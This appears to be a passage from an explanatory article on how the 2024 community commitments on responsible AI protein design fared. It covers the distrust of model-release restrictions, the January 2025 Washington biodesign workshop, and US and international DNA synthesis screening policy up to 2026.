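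The survey was small, and people chose whether to take part, so it can't represent the whole field. It also doesn't show that protein designers reject restrictions in principle, since a scientist might accept that some tools should stay private and still think a particular company was using safety as an excuse.

The distrust is still a problem for the community statement, because developers decide for themselves whether a model is too risky to release. Carter and colleagues foresaw the suspicion and wrote that nobody should exaggerate risks as an excuse to limit open science. They also asked developers to disclose serious risks to "appropriate audiences" but avoid publishing a guide to misuse. So a developer with a genuine reason to withhold a model may be unable to prove it to sceptical colleagues. Independent reviewers with private access to the evidence might help, but the statement doesn't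 require any.

### The Washington workshop

On 10 January 2025, scientists and policy specialists met in Washington, DC, for the Responsible Biodesign Workshop. It opened with a presentation of the community statement, and one of its four sessions covered how to carry out the commitments, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025). Other sessions were about preparing for pandemics and regulating the step from computer design to physical product. The evening before, researchers gave talks to teach policy staff about protein design.

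Twelve authors published the recommendations that June. Haydon is listed last in Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025), *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*. In biology, the last author is often a senior one, but the position does not prove that he led the work. He and four of the other authors had also prepared the 2024 statement.

Rivera and colleagues call for DNA screening that can handle AI-designed sequences, an assessment of the risks and benefits of design tools, and lasting contact between scientists and policy staff. They address funders and policy staff as well as scientists. This partly answers the complaint that the 2024 commitments were too general, because funders can pay for better screening software, which individual signatories usually can't do.

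The comment that Curtis and colleagues had sent the month before the workshop gives examples of what such measures could be. They suggested grants and competitions to develop better screening tools, and fellowships to place scientists in government. They also thought that getting every supplier to screen and keeping track of orders might be more urgent than inventing new techniques. Curtis and Stephen McCarthy, two of the four people who prepared the comment, also helped write the workshop report.

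The report is Haydon's latest known publication on biosecurity.

### DNA screening and the commitments in 2026

The US government has since tightened its rules. A May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework, and the White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. It will take full effect in October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. Suppliers must check customers, report suspicious orders and keep screening records for at least eight years.

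Benchtop synthesizers will have to reject any job that an approved system hasn't authorised. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, penalties that the 2024 commitments lacked.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a security organisation in Washington. Kosal anticipated this gap in 2024. Members of both parties in Congress have introduced bills on screening. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

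The June 2026 open letter asked Congress to make both screening and recordkeeping compulsory. The 2024 statement's drafters had left out recordkeeping. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the letter. So did Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had signed the 2024 statement, and Emily Leproust of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, who had supported it.

Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on screening too. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that US rules could change practice abroad, because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. Much work remains, and in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030.

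The new policy will require federally funded scientists in the United States to buy screened DNA as a condition of their grants, so the promise to do so will matter more for signatories who work abroad or with private money. The commitments to evaluate AI models and limit the release of risky ones remain voluntary. The signatories also promised to revise the text as needed, but it still carried its original date when the organisers updated the list of names in April 2025.
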